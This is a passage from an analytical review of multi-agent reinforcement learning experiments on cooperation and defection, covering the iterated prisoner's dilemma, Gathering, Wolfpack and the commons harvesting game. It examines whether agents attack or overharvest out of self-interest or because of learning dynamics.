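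In both runs, each agent follows the gradient of its own payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's. Constant defection is an equilibrium, and so is generous tit-for-tat, because no strategy does better than any other against generous tit-for-tat. The same self-interest led to defection in the equal-rate run and cooperation in the second, so self-interest alone does not explain the defection. Still, each agent in the defecting population calculated correctly that it would gain immediately by cooperating less.

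The cooperative outcome is more fragile when all agents learn equally fast. Starting from generous tit-for-tat, Wolfe and Plotkin raised every agent's q by one millionth. The equal-rate population fell back into defection, while the population with uneven rates recovered after a temporary decline. They also ran 500 simulations of each kind in which they disturbed random fractions of the population, and high reciprocity always returned with uneven rates and never with equal ones.

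Uneven rates do not guarantee cooperation. In populations of 1,000, the outcome depended almost entirely on the ratio of benefit to cost and on how widely the rates varied, and at some ratios no amount of variation produced cooperation. In populations of ten, identical settings led to cooperation in some runs and defection in others. The apple games had two agents or about a dozen, so the result for large populations may not apply to them.

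Part of the explanation also rests on simulation rather than proof. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a condition under which a population in the unforgiving stage must end in constant defection, and the equal-rate population met it by step 1,900. Their corresponding condition for tit-for-tat assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but in the simulation forgiveness began to rise before the population had met that condition.

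The model also leaves out most of what makes the apple games difficult. An agent in the model has only two numbers to adjust, and it knows exactly how a small change in either would affect its payoff against everyone. It doesn't have to find apples, interpret a partial view of a map or guess which earlier action caused a reward. The model shows that learning rates can determine whether agents defect or cooperate, but not that they did so in Gathering or the commons game.

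### Fixed pairs and changing partners

McAvoy and colleagues varied how long learners stayed with the same partner. Their 1,000 agents used the same kind of strategy as Foerster and colleagues' learners, with five probabilities and responses based on both players' last moves. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner 0. Games lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After each game, both players adjusted their strategies by one small step along the exact gradient of their own payoff.

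When McAvoy and colleagues kept the agents in fixed pairs, most pairs ended near mutual defection and the average payoff settled slightly above 1. When they shuffled the partners before every learning step, the average payoff fell at first and then climbed to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. The agents had the same rewards, learning rule and learning rate in both cases.

When two players with low reciprocity are always paired together, they teach each other to defect, and no other player can interrupt the process. A population with shuffled pairings also drifts towards defection, but some agents remain close to tit-for-tat. Over many encounters, these agents give one defector after another a reason to cooperate. As cooperation spreads, the tit-for-tat agents gain by becoming more forgiving, up to the point where others could exploit them.

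This depends on having some reciprocal agents at the start. McAvoy and colleagues note that partner-swapping will not help if every agent begins by always defecting. They drew the initial probabilities mostly from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, which makes strategies close to tit-for-tat fairly common. An even spread of starting values gave similar results. A cruder learning rule, under which an agent tried a nearby strategy against its current partner and kept it only if it earned more, also gave similar results, so the effect does not require exact gradients.

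Since all these agents learned at the same rate, uneven rates aren't necessary for cooperation either. It is less clear why McAvoy and colleagues' population cooperated when Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population did not. Noise may be part of the reason. McAvoy and colleagues' agents learned from one random partner at a time, which makes each update noisy, and Wolfe and Plotkin found that equal-rate populations also approached generous tit-for-tat when random noise was added to their updates. Noise can't be the whole reason, though, because cooperation also emerged when McAvoy and colleagues solved an equation for an infinite population, in which only the average effect of learning on each strategy matters.

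Whether a model averages the updates before or after limiting them may also matter. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, if an agent's chance of cooperating is already zero, meeting a defector can't lower it, but then meeting a reciprocal agent can raise it. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents average over all opponents before they update, so many defectors can cancel out the influence of a few reciprocal agents.

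Changing partners is an advantage in some games, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, but not in all. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which two players do best when one goes along with the other's preference, earning 2 while the other earns 3. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would give way, but shuffled agents had trouble doing so because an arrangement made with one partner didn't carry over to the next.

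### What noise does to Q-learners

Q-learners are subject to sampling noise as well as exploration noise. Sampling noise is the error in an agent's estimates that comes from seeing only a limited number of rewards. The two kinds of noise can have opposite effects on cooperation.

Exploration directly weakens reciprocity. If an agent picks between its two actions at random with probability ε, its chance of cooperating moves towards one half whether the other player cooperated or defected, and its reciprocity shrinks from r to (1 − ε)r. At ε = 0.1, tit-for-tat has an effective reciprocity of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example. At ε = 1, every agent has zero reciprocity, so defecting is the best response to all of them.

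Training runs often start with a high ε and reduce it gradually, as both apple games did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way would first learn to defect, because defection earns more reward while exploration is high. Once exploration is low enough for reciprocity to be worthwhile, there may be no reciprocal agents left to learn from. Something similar could happen in games played on a map, though the calculation for two actions doesn't prove it.

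*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports an early experiment on this question, in which various Q-learners trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had much more difficulty against each other. Agents that remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer did best.

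The agents could learn the best response to tit-for-tat, so a general inability to learn from delayed consequences doesn't explain their trouble with each other. Sandholm and Crites give two other reasons: the other learner kept changing, which made the environment non-stationary, and, unlike tit-for-tat, it had no built-in policy of encouraging cooperation. Because the two opponents differ in both ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. Freezing a trained Q-learner and training a new one against it would remove the non-stationarity while keeping an opponent not designed to reward cooperation.

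Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, separate the effects of exploration and sampling noise. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next situation by averaging over the actions the agent would take there, including random ones, instead of using only the best available action. The two agents each remembered both players' last moves. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. In one version of the game, a lone defector got 1.5 and the cooperator got −0.2.

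Three strategies can be stable for these learners when both agents use the same one. Constant defection is stable at every setting. The other two are a version of grim trigger, in which each agent cooperates only if both cooperated in the previous round, and win-stay, lose-shift, in which each agent cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round. Tit-for-tat is not stable here.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes much faster than grim trigger. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. Under grim trigger, an accidental defection leads to mutual defection that lasts until both agents accidentally cooperate in the same round. With ε = 0.01, each agent makes an accidental move about once in 200 rounds. Under grim trigger, mutual cooperation therefore lasts about 100 rounds on average before breaking down, and recovery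 takes about 40,000.

For win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, agents must be patient enough to care about the single round of punishment. Writing T for the lone defector's payoff and S for its victim's, Barfuss and Meylahn derive the condition

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

Without exploration, the strategy is stable if γ > T − 1, because a defector gains T − 1 at once and loses 1 in the following round. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the required γ is 0.5 with no exploration, about 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and about 0.93 at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.35 it is above 1, so the strategy can't be stable however much the agents value the future. Heavy exploration can therefore make cooperation impossible in this game.

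Agents may fail to learn a strategy even when it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed sampling noise by giving the agents exact averages instead of individual rewards. When each agent jumped straight to the best response to the other's current strategy, at most 1.6 per cent of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. Smaller updates raised this share to between 40 and 50 per cent at the best settings, which required a learning rate and ε both below about 0.1.

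Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the noise by having agents learn from a limited batch of experience, such as 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. Over 80 per cent of runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift, so cooperation was more likely with imperfect information than with perfect information. They suspect that noise moves pairs out of defection and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, so more pairs end up in win-stay, lose-shift over time. The shares of the three strategies during training fit this explanation, but Barfuss and Meylahn present it as a hypothesis and call for a formal treatment of the fluctuations.

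Cooperation also took a long time to emerge. Agents that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds, and agents that learned in batches needed about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites stopped too early and allowed too little exploration to see much cooperation. This fits Sandholm and Crites's finding that longer exploration helped. Defection at the end of a short training run may therefore be only a stage in learning.

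Noise doesn't lead every pair of learners to cooperate, however. Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the updates of 1,000 isolated pairs of gradient learners, and 98.9 per cent of the pairs fell below 5 per cent cooperation. These agents' strategies depended only on the other player's last move, so they could not have learned win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last move. But this restriction can't be the only obstacle for gradient learners, because McAvoy and colleagues' fixed pairs could represent win-stay, lose-shift and mostly defected anyway, as did Foerster and colleagues' naive learners with exact gradients.

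Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* predicts the result without simulations. It shows that a wide class of methods, including Q-learning, always converges to one of two states, and that a formula combining the learning rate with the payoffs determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners that remember one round, and used the payoffs to predict when they would find cooperative strategies that survive errors. Payoffs clearly matter, but where the learning rate can also change the outcome, the payoffs alone don't explain why the agents defected.

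Other learning rules can favour cooperation for different reasons. Fatima and colleagues survey models in which an agent compares each payoff with an aspiration level and becomes more likely to repeat an action if its payoff exceeded that level. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each agent 3, mutual defection pays each 1, a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and both agents have an aspiration level of 2. After mutual cooperation, both have received more than 2, so they tend to continue. After mutual defection, both have received less, so they tend to switch. If only one defects, the cooperator becomes more likely to defect too, which would leave both below their aspiration level.

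Fatima and colleagues also report a mathematical result that two agents whose aspirations adjust to their experience eventually cooperate most of the time, if the aspirations adjust at certain speeds. These agents care only about their own payoffs, but they stop changing their behavior once they are doing well enough, rather than looking for a best response. This can keep them cooperating even when one could gain a little more by defecting.

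### Pricing algorithms and the forced price cut

Sellers face a similar dilemma when they set prices. If two shops both charge a high price, both do well. Either could win customers by undercutting the other, but if both cut prices, both earn less. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation between the sellers and cutting them is defection, although this cooperation harms customers. Fatima and colleagues include pricing algorithms among their examples of real social dilemmas, citing Calvano and colleagues (2020). Barfuss and Meylahn mention the concern that such algorithms could learn to collude without anyone intending it.

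*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses Q-learners that remember one round. It keeps the randomness of ordinary Q-learning, which earlier theoretical work had averaged out.

Two Q-learning sellers may settle on high prices because they have learned that a price cut provokes retaliation, in which case high prices serve each seller's interest. But they may instead have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. They might have explored low prices too little, or tried them mainly while the other seller was also experimenting, and so misjudged what a cut would earn now. High prices would then be a product of incomplete learning, as attack or overharvesting might be.

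An experimenter can investigate this by forcing a price cut. After training, they freeze both sellers' policies, turn off exploration, and override one seller's choice with a low price for one period. Both policies then run normally. If the other seller responds by cutting its own price for long enough to make the original cut unprofitable, the policies contain an effective punishment. If it keeps charging the high price, the first seller could have gained by undercutting it.

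The table shows the results this test would give in Barfuss and Meylahn's prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and γ = 0.99. Both agents have been cooperating, and the experimenter forces agent A to defect once. The last column compares A's discounted return with what it would have earned if both agents had kept cooperating.

| Strategy of both agents | Next round | Later rounds | Change in A's return |
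|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Gains 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect | Both cooperate | Loses about 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Only B defects | They take turns defecting | Loses about 35 |
| Grim trigger | Both defect | Both keep defecting | Loses about 98.5 |

Before the forced defection, all four pairs behave identically. Afterwards, A has a reason to defect again only in the pair that always cooperates. That pair's cooperation is a failure to pursue self-interest, even though it benefits both agents.

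When there are many possible prices, two trained sellers may have visited a particular combination of high and low prices only a few times, so their estimates for it could be poor. A sudden price cut by the rival might then be an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar situation rather than a learned punishment. Repeating the test with cuts of different sizes would help distinguish the two. Training a new seller against the frozen rival would show whether any lasting pattern of undercutting is profitable.

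The same test can help explain defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter can force a habitual defector to cooperate in some rounds and defect in others, and record how often its co-player cooperates after each. The difference between the two frequencies is an estimate of the co-player's reciprocity r. If the co-player cooperates 70 per cent of the time after a forced cooperation and 10 per cent after a forced defection, r is 0.6. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, cooperating would then give the defector a higher payoff than defecting, so it has failed to learn what is in its own interest. If the difference is close to zero, defecting is the best response to that co-player. Agents with a longer memory may need several rounds of forced cooperation before they respond, so forcing one round at a time may not detect their reciprocity.

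## Experiments on attack: the Gathering game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent defects by choosing one of two moves. To attack in Gathering, an agent has to find its rival, face it and hit it twice. It has to learn this from an image of coloured squares while also learning to collect apples. Poor learning could therefore prevent attacks as easily as cause them.

### Training and results

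Leibo and colleagues trained their agents in pairs. Each agent saw a window of the grid reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At every step it could move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still. Each agent had a deep Q-network, a neural network that took the image as input and estimated the return from each action, called its Q-value. The default network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

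Each agent also stored its recent experience in a replay buffer and trained its network on random samples from it. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The default buffer held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after two hits. Slow regrowth makes apples scarce. When removal is long, the victim loses more and the shooter gets more time alone. They measured aggression as the number of beam actions an agent took divided by the time both agents were in play.

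The trained agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

### When an attack is worth the time

Since a hit earns nothing, a self-interested agent should attack only if the extra apples make up for the time spent. A simplified calculation shows when they do. Suppose that m apples grow per step and that one agent can collect at most c per step. When both agents are in play and share evenly, each collects m/2, or c if that is less. An agent left alone collects m, or c if that is less. If a removal lasts N steps, and an attack takes k steps during which the attacker collects nothing, attacking pays when

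N [min(m, c) − min(m/2, c)] > k min(m/2, c)

Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step (c = 0.2) and a removed agent stays out for 25 steps (N = 25). If 0.1 apples grow per step, removing the rival gains the attacker 1.25 apples, and the attacker loses 0.05 apples for each step it spends attacking, so it benefits if the attack takes fewer than 25 steps. At 0.3 apples per step, it benefits only if the attack takes about 8 steps or fewer. Doubling the removal time doubles both limits. At 0.4 or above, both agents already collect as fast as they can, so removing the rival gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for the lack of attacks where apples were most abundant.

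Both findings are therefore what we would expect from a self-interested agent whose rival's policy is fixed. They don't rule out that selfish agents could have avoided attacking each other. An agent that expected retaliation for the rest of the episode would have more to lose by attacking, but these agents had no memory, so a rival returning to the game could not retaliate for having been hit.

### What the beam count measures

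Exploration accounts for some of the firing. At the final exploration rate, random actions alone make an agent fire on 0.1 × 1/8 = 1.25 per cent of steps. But the exploration schedule was the same in every environment, so random firing can't directly explain why some environments produced much more aggressive agents than others.

The count also includes misses. Suppose two agents each remove their rival once every 50 steps of shared play. If one needs two shots and the other needs ten, their rates of fire are 4 and 20 per cent, although they do the same harm.

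Dividing by the time both agents are in play creates a further problem. Leibo and colleagues do not say whether the total includes shots fired while the rival was out of the game. If it does, long removals would raise the rate even without extra aggression. For example, an agent in play for 600 steps, only 200 of them with its rival, would fire 7.5 random shots on average. Dividing those shots by 200 gives a rate of 3.75 per cent, three times the expected floor of 1.25 per cent.

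Scarcity could have a similar effect. Firing uses up one step and has no other penalty, and an agent with no apple in reach has little else to do with that step, so some of the extra beam use when apples are scarce may be idle firing. Counting removals per step of shared play would give a better measure of harm. A control game in which the beam did nothing would show how much agents fire without any reason to attack.

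These problems cast doubt on the size of the effect more than its direction. Idle shots are unlikely to explain all of it, because the agents fired most when attacking would increase their reward.

### How the payoff matrix was built

Agents may attack often without gaining from it, so Leibo and colleagues tested whether attacking pays off in rewards by playing trained policies against each other. They took cooperative policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from environments with scarce apples and long removals. They drew two policies of each kind, matched them for an episode and recorded the rewards in a two-by-two table. They repeated this with new draws until the average rewards stabilized, and built a separate table for each combination of regrowth time and removal time.

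Some combinations produced no social dilemma, but most of the others produced a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking a peaceful agent was better than leaving it alone, because the attacker could remove its rival and take all the apples. Attacking was also better against another attacker. Two attackers typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an attacker never got.

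In these settings, an agent choosing between the two kinds of policy before the episode began would do best to choose an attacking one, whatever its rival chose. This is reasonable evidence that attacking was profitable and not just a leftover from training.

### What the payoff matrix leaves out

The matrix covers only two kinds of policy, so it doesn't show that attacking is a best response among all possible policies. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of methods that estimate a game's payoffs by simulation, notes this limit. It defines a player's regret as the most the player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An attacker with no regret in the two-policy matrix may still have a lot of regret in the full game, where it could switch to a policy the matrix leaves out.

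For example, suppose that against an attacker, another attacker earns 1 and a peaceful agent earns 0. Attacking is the better of the two. But if a third kind of agent, which dodges the beam and keeps collecting apples, would earn 2 against an attacker, then attacking is not a best response to attacking, and the attacker's regret is 1. The original table would not show this, because it leaves out the dodging agent.

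The table also treats 1,000 steps of play as a single choice, so it leaves out policies under which an agent remembers an attack and retaliates. Such policies could support a peaceful equilibrium, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The two sets of policies also came from different environments. Agents trained where apples were scarce may have learned to search for them differently as well as to shoot more, so a difference in earnings may not come entirely from aggression. Agents trained in the environment where the researchers compared the two sets might not have learned either one.

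Pairing agents that did not train together may also distort the payoffs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several pairs of independent learners separately and then swapped their partners. In a small laser-tag game, where agents scored by hitting each other, swapping lowered their rewards by about 34 per cent. It had little effect in a version of gathering with apples but no tagging. The original Gathering game has both apples and tagging, so the payoffs involving attackers may depend on whether the two agents trained together.

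Lanctot and colleagues also describe a way to search for the missing policies, based on an older method called double oracle. Researchers start with a few policies and find an equilibrium of the payoff table. They then train a new policy for each player to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, add the new policies to the table and repeat. If a dodging agent could beat the attackers, this procedure might find it. Leibo and colleagues did not extend their table in this way or train a new agent against a frozen attacker.

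### Changing patience, network size and experience

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping their rewards selfish. Agents with a higher discount factor γ attacked more readily, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the delay between an attack and its benefit. If short-sightedness were causing the attacks, these more patient agents should have attacked less.

Agents with larger networks also attacked more. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reports this difference at every level of scarcity. The original paper attributes it to attacking being harder to learn than collecting apples peacefully. An attacker has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful agent can mostly ignore its rival. Agents with small networks may therefore have been peaceful partly because they could not learn to attack well.

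The larger networks fired more, which is evidence against the idea that agents attack because they are too limited to learn anything better. This also makes the beam count a little more convincing, since an agent with better aim should need fewer shots per removal.

But an agent with a larger network still treats its rival as part of the environment, has no memory of earlier steps and ignores its own effect on what the rival learns. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learner without these limitations would attack.

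The third change, a larger replay buffer, had the opposite effect. Agents with a buffer of one million steps attacked less than agents with the default 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger buffer gives an agent more experience of its rival's policy, which helps it more with avoiding the rival's beam than with aiming its own. On this account, self-interested agents attack less because their rivals get better at escaping, which makes attacks less worthwhile.

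Another possible explanation is that the larger buffer reduces attacks by making the agents worse at them. A buffer of a million steps reaches back about 1,000 episodes instead of 100, so it contains more games against outdated versions of the rival. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that such old experience can confuse independent learners. It might make it harder for an agent to learn where the rival will go, and therefore harder to hit it.

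The two explanations predict different results for a new agent trained against frozen copies of the large-buffer agents. If those agents are good at escaping, the new agent should also find attacking unprofitable. If they are peaceful because outdated experience kept them from learning to aim, the new agent could learn to attack and earn more than the agent it replaced. Until someone runs a test like this, the buffer result is consistent with the training method affecting how much agents attack, independently of what would serve them best.

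In their summary, Leibo and colleagues describe the trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational, self-interested agent of economic theory. These results don't support a description that strong, because a perfectly rational agent facing a given rival would choose the same policy whatever buffer size its designer used.

### When cooperation is harder to learn

In Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, the cooperative policy is the more difficult one. Two agents, called wolves, chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. A wolf defects by hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

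The wolves cooperated more when the reward for a joint capture was higher and when the capture radius was larger. Some pairs learned to find each other first and then hunt together. In others, the first wolf to find the prey waited nearby for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues built payoff matrices for Wolfpack as they had for Gathering, this time taking cooperative policies from training with a large radius and group bonus and defecting policies from training with small ones. Depending on the setting, they found prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of chicken. Changing the agents had these effects on defection in the two games:

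| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More | More |
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Larger replay buffer | Less | Less |

According to Leibo and colleagues, the larger network reduced lone hunting because hunting together requires an agent to keep track of its partner, and a small network has more trouble learning this. The larger buffer gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. They explain the effect of γ only for Gathering. It isn't obvious why patience should encourage lone hunting, since a patient wolf should be more willing to wait for its partner.

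Defection in Wolfpack therefore comes partly from limited ability. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more, although their rewards and learning rule were the same. In both games, agents with small networks tended to learn the easier policy, which was peaceful collecting in Gathering and lone hunting in Wolfpack. Knowing that an agent is selfish and that its payoff matrix is a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to predict how a more capable version of it will behave.

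### How far later work has checked these findings

Wang and colleagues trained agents in Gathering with a different learning method, actor-critic, which adjusts a policy directly using a separate estimate of future reward. Apples grew back after 40 steps, and two hits removed an agent for 20 steps.

Wang and colleagues trained defecting policies on each agent's own reward alone, and cooperative policies on that reward plus half of the other agent's. They blended the two kinds of policy in different proportions and played the blends against each other. An agent earned more as it became less cooperative, whatever fixed degree of cooperation its rival had, but the pair earned more in total when both were cooperative, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Because all the policies came from the same environment, this result avoids one weakness of the original matrix.

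Wang and colleagues also built a kind of agent that the matrix doesn't include. It uses the last 50 states of the game to estimate how cooperative its rival is, then chooses a policy slightly more cooperative than the estimate. Two of these agents reached full cooperation even when both began by attacking, so attacking doesn't have to persist when agents can respond to each other.

It is less clear whether a selfish agent would choose to play this way. Wang and colleagues designed the reciprocity themselves rather than having agents discover it while learning to maximise their own rewards. Against a rival that kept switching between cooperation and attack, the reciprocating agent earned more than an agent that always cooperated. When they compared it with an agent that always attacked, they reported an improvement only in the pair's total reward, so the attacker might still have earned more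 for itself.

Yasir and colleagues applied the payoff-matrix method to the three variants of their grid game in which agents had settled for gathering plants. All three matrices were Stag Hunts, so hunting together was the better outcome, but the agents did not learn to do it without help. This supports the conclusion from Gathering and Wolfpack that agents' behavior depends on how hard a policy is to learn as well as on its payoff.

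In the Stag Hunt game, Yasir and colleagues also tried discount factors (γ) from 0.98 to 0.999 in their search over training settings, and the agents still gathered plants. This doesn't contradict the effect of γ in Gathering, because agents in Stag Hunt can't attack each other.

A more recent variant replaces reinforcement learning with a large language model that writes the agents' policies as code. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had ten agents run the same program in Gathering, then gave the model feedback for improving the program. Gallego told the model to maximise the average reward per agent. When the feedback covered reward alone, the model wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When it also included measures such as equality and how long agents stayed in play, the model wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked.

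Every agent ran the same program and the goal was their average reward, so these combat routines were mistakes and could not have served one agent at the others' expense. Gallego's result shows that attacks in Gathering can arise without a selfish objective, although a language model writing code may make very different mistakes from a Q-learner training by trial and error.

Other papers that mention Gathering provide less of a check on these experiments than the shared name suggests. Lanctot and colleagues use a version without tagging. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name for Perolat and colleagues' commons game.

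The prisoner's dilemma payoffs therefore have some independent support from a different learning method in one version of the game. None of these later experiments repeats the original tests of scarcity and removal time, or the comparisons of γ, network size and buffer size, so those findings still rest on the 2017 experiments. A replication could start from HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open-source environment modelled on Gathering, but its demonstration runs a trained agent against a random one, which would not show how two learners come to attack each other.

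## Experiments on overharvest: the commons game

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents can destroy the apple supply, unlike in Gathering, where every apple grows back after a set time. Twelve independent learners, each with a small deep Q-network like those in Gathering, harvest apples that regrow faster where more apples remain within two squares. The table gives the full rule, and its last column shows the average wait for an apple to regrow if the number of apples nearby stays the same.

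| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The agents can also tag each other with a beam, and one hit removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit earns no reward, and the shooter loses only the time spent chasing and aiming.

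### What a lone agent learned

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The trained agent's returns rose steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal policy for that map, harvesting without exhausting the supply. An agent using Q-learning with this kind of network can therefore learn to limit its harvest.

The twelve agents then trained on a much larger map, so the comparison between one agent and twelve changes both the number of agents and the size of the map. On a small map, an agent soon returns to a patch it has stripped, and it sees a larger share of the map at once. Both make it easier to learn that taking too many apples now leaves fewer for later. Some of the group's difficulty could therefore come from the larger map rather than from the other agents.

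Perolat and colleagues changed maps because a lone agent would have had little need for restraint on the large one, which they designed so that a single agent could not exhaust it. A cleaner comparison would use one map that even a single agent can exhaust, and add agents a few at a time.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with several measures. Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500 if the group harvests steadily throughout, and about 250 if the group harvests at an even pace but strips the map by step 500. Peace measures how much time agents spend in play rather than sitting out after a hit.

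Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they came across, which left most of the supply intact. The total harvest was close to its highest level. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches and to stop tagging, because tagging brought them no benefit at this stage.

The collapse began around episode 900. Every agent now harvested as fast as it could, and by about 500 steps into an episode there were no apples left and none could grow. At the low point, near episode 1,500, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. They would all have collected more if they had gone back to random movement together, but an agent that did so alone would have left its apples to the eleven others, which were still harvesting efficiently.

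The harvest then recovered. With apples so scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and eventually they tagged each other even when apples were fairly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse. Tagging helped preserve the apples because it reduced the number of harvesters. If every agent were hit 20 times in a 1,000-step episode, each would be out for half of it, and on average only six of the twelve would be harvesting.

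This experiment therefore seems to support different conclusions about selfish learners at different points in training. A researcher who stopped at episode 800 would have concluded that they share a resource quite well. At episode 1,500 they ruin it, and by episode 3,900 they preserve it while constantly fighting.

The timing also counts against exploration noise as the main cause of overharvesting. Random actions became rarer over training, yet the apple supply held up best near the start, when behavior was most random, because agents acting randomly harvest poorly. The remaining noise may still have done some harm later, when a random step could take the last apple in a patch.

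### Restraint or exclusion

*Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) say that agents adopt more sustainable ways of harvesting in the same phase. If the agents had learned to hold back voluntarily, they should have been able to do so without the beam.

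Perolat and colleagues reran the experiment with the beam disabled. Sustainability was considerably lower than in the original version, and agents often exhausted the apples before an episode ended. This supports the first reading, at least for most of the recovery.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent learned to guard a small part of the map and drive the others out. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples in this territory, and it earned more than the unarmed agents, which roamed a larger area and depleted it.

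The armed agent probably held back because it could expect to eat nearly everything it saved, rather than the twelfth it would get in a patch open to all. It therefore had the same reason to hold back as an agent playing alone.

This result is better evidence for the role of incentives than the lone agent on its small map. All twelve agents learned at the same time, on the same map and with the same learning rule. One still learned restraint, so these conditions don't make overharvesting inevitable. But guarding a territory also makes learning easier. When nobody else eats there, any bare patch is the owner's doing, and fewer of the changes in its surroundings come from other agents' learning. The experiment can't separate these advantages from the change in incentives.

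Exclusion also made the agents' earnings less equal, even when all of them had beams. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions that had one or several entrances. A region with a single entrance was easy to guard, and the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. The agents had identical rewards and learning rules, so how much each earned depended partly on which one happened to learn first.

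### Learners that don't recover

Later experiments found the same collapse but differed on the recovery. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports that selfish agents did well early in training, but depleted the apples sooner in each episode as they became more efficient, so the group's return fell. It describes a later recovery in a group that included agents built to imitate another agent's behavior. Caftory and colleagues reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-networks, although the agents needed a great deal of training.

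Caftory and colleagues got a different result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their PPO agents learned to overharvest and never stopped, even with prolonged training and under a range of settings. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), selfish actor-critic agents also peaked, then settled well below that peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

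Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the data each method learns from. PPO learns only from recent games, so once every game ends in an early collapse, its agents no longer see what happens when apples are plentiful. A Q-learner's replay buffer may still contain games from before these collapses began. This explanation is tentative, and they did not test it, for example by giving the Q-learners a very short buffer.

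Since the PPO agents and the Q-learners had the same selfish reward, self-interest can't explain why only the Q-learners recovered. The PPO agents may even have been failing to serve their own interests. If tagging increases an agent's reward when apples are scarce, as it did for Perolat and colleagues' agents, an agent that never learns to tag gets less reward than it could. One could test this by freezing a group of PPO agents and training a Q-learner in place of one of them. If it learned to guard a patch and collected more reward than the agent it replaced, the group was not in equilibrium.

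### When every agent gains by tagging

To see whether tagging increases an agent's reward, Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which extends the payoff matrix from two players to many. Each agent chooses either a policy that tags or one that doesn't. The diagram shows an agent's reward for each choice, depending on how many of the others don't tag.

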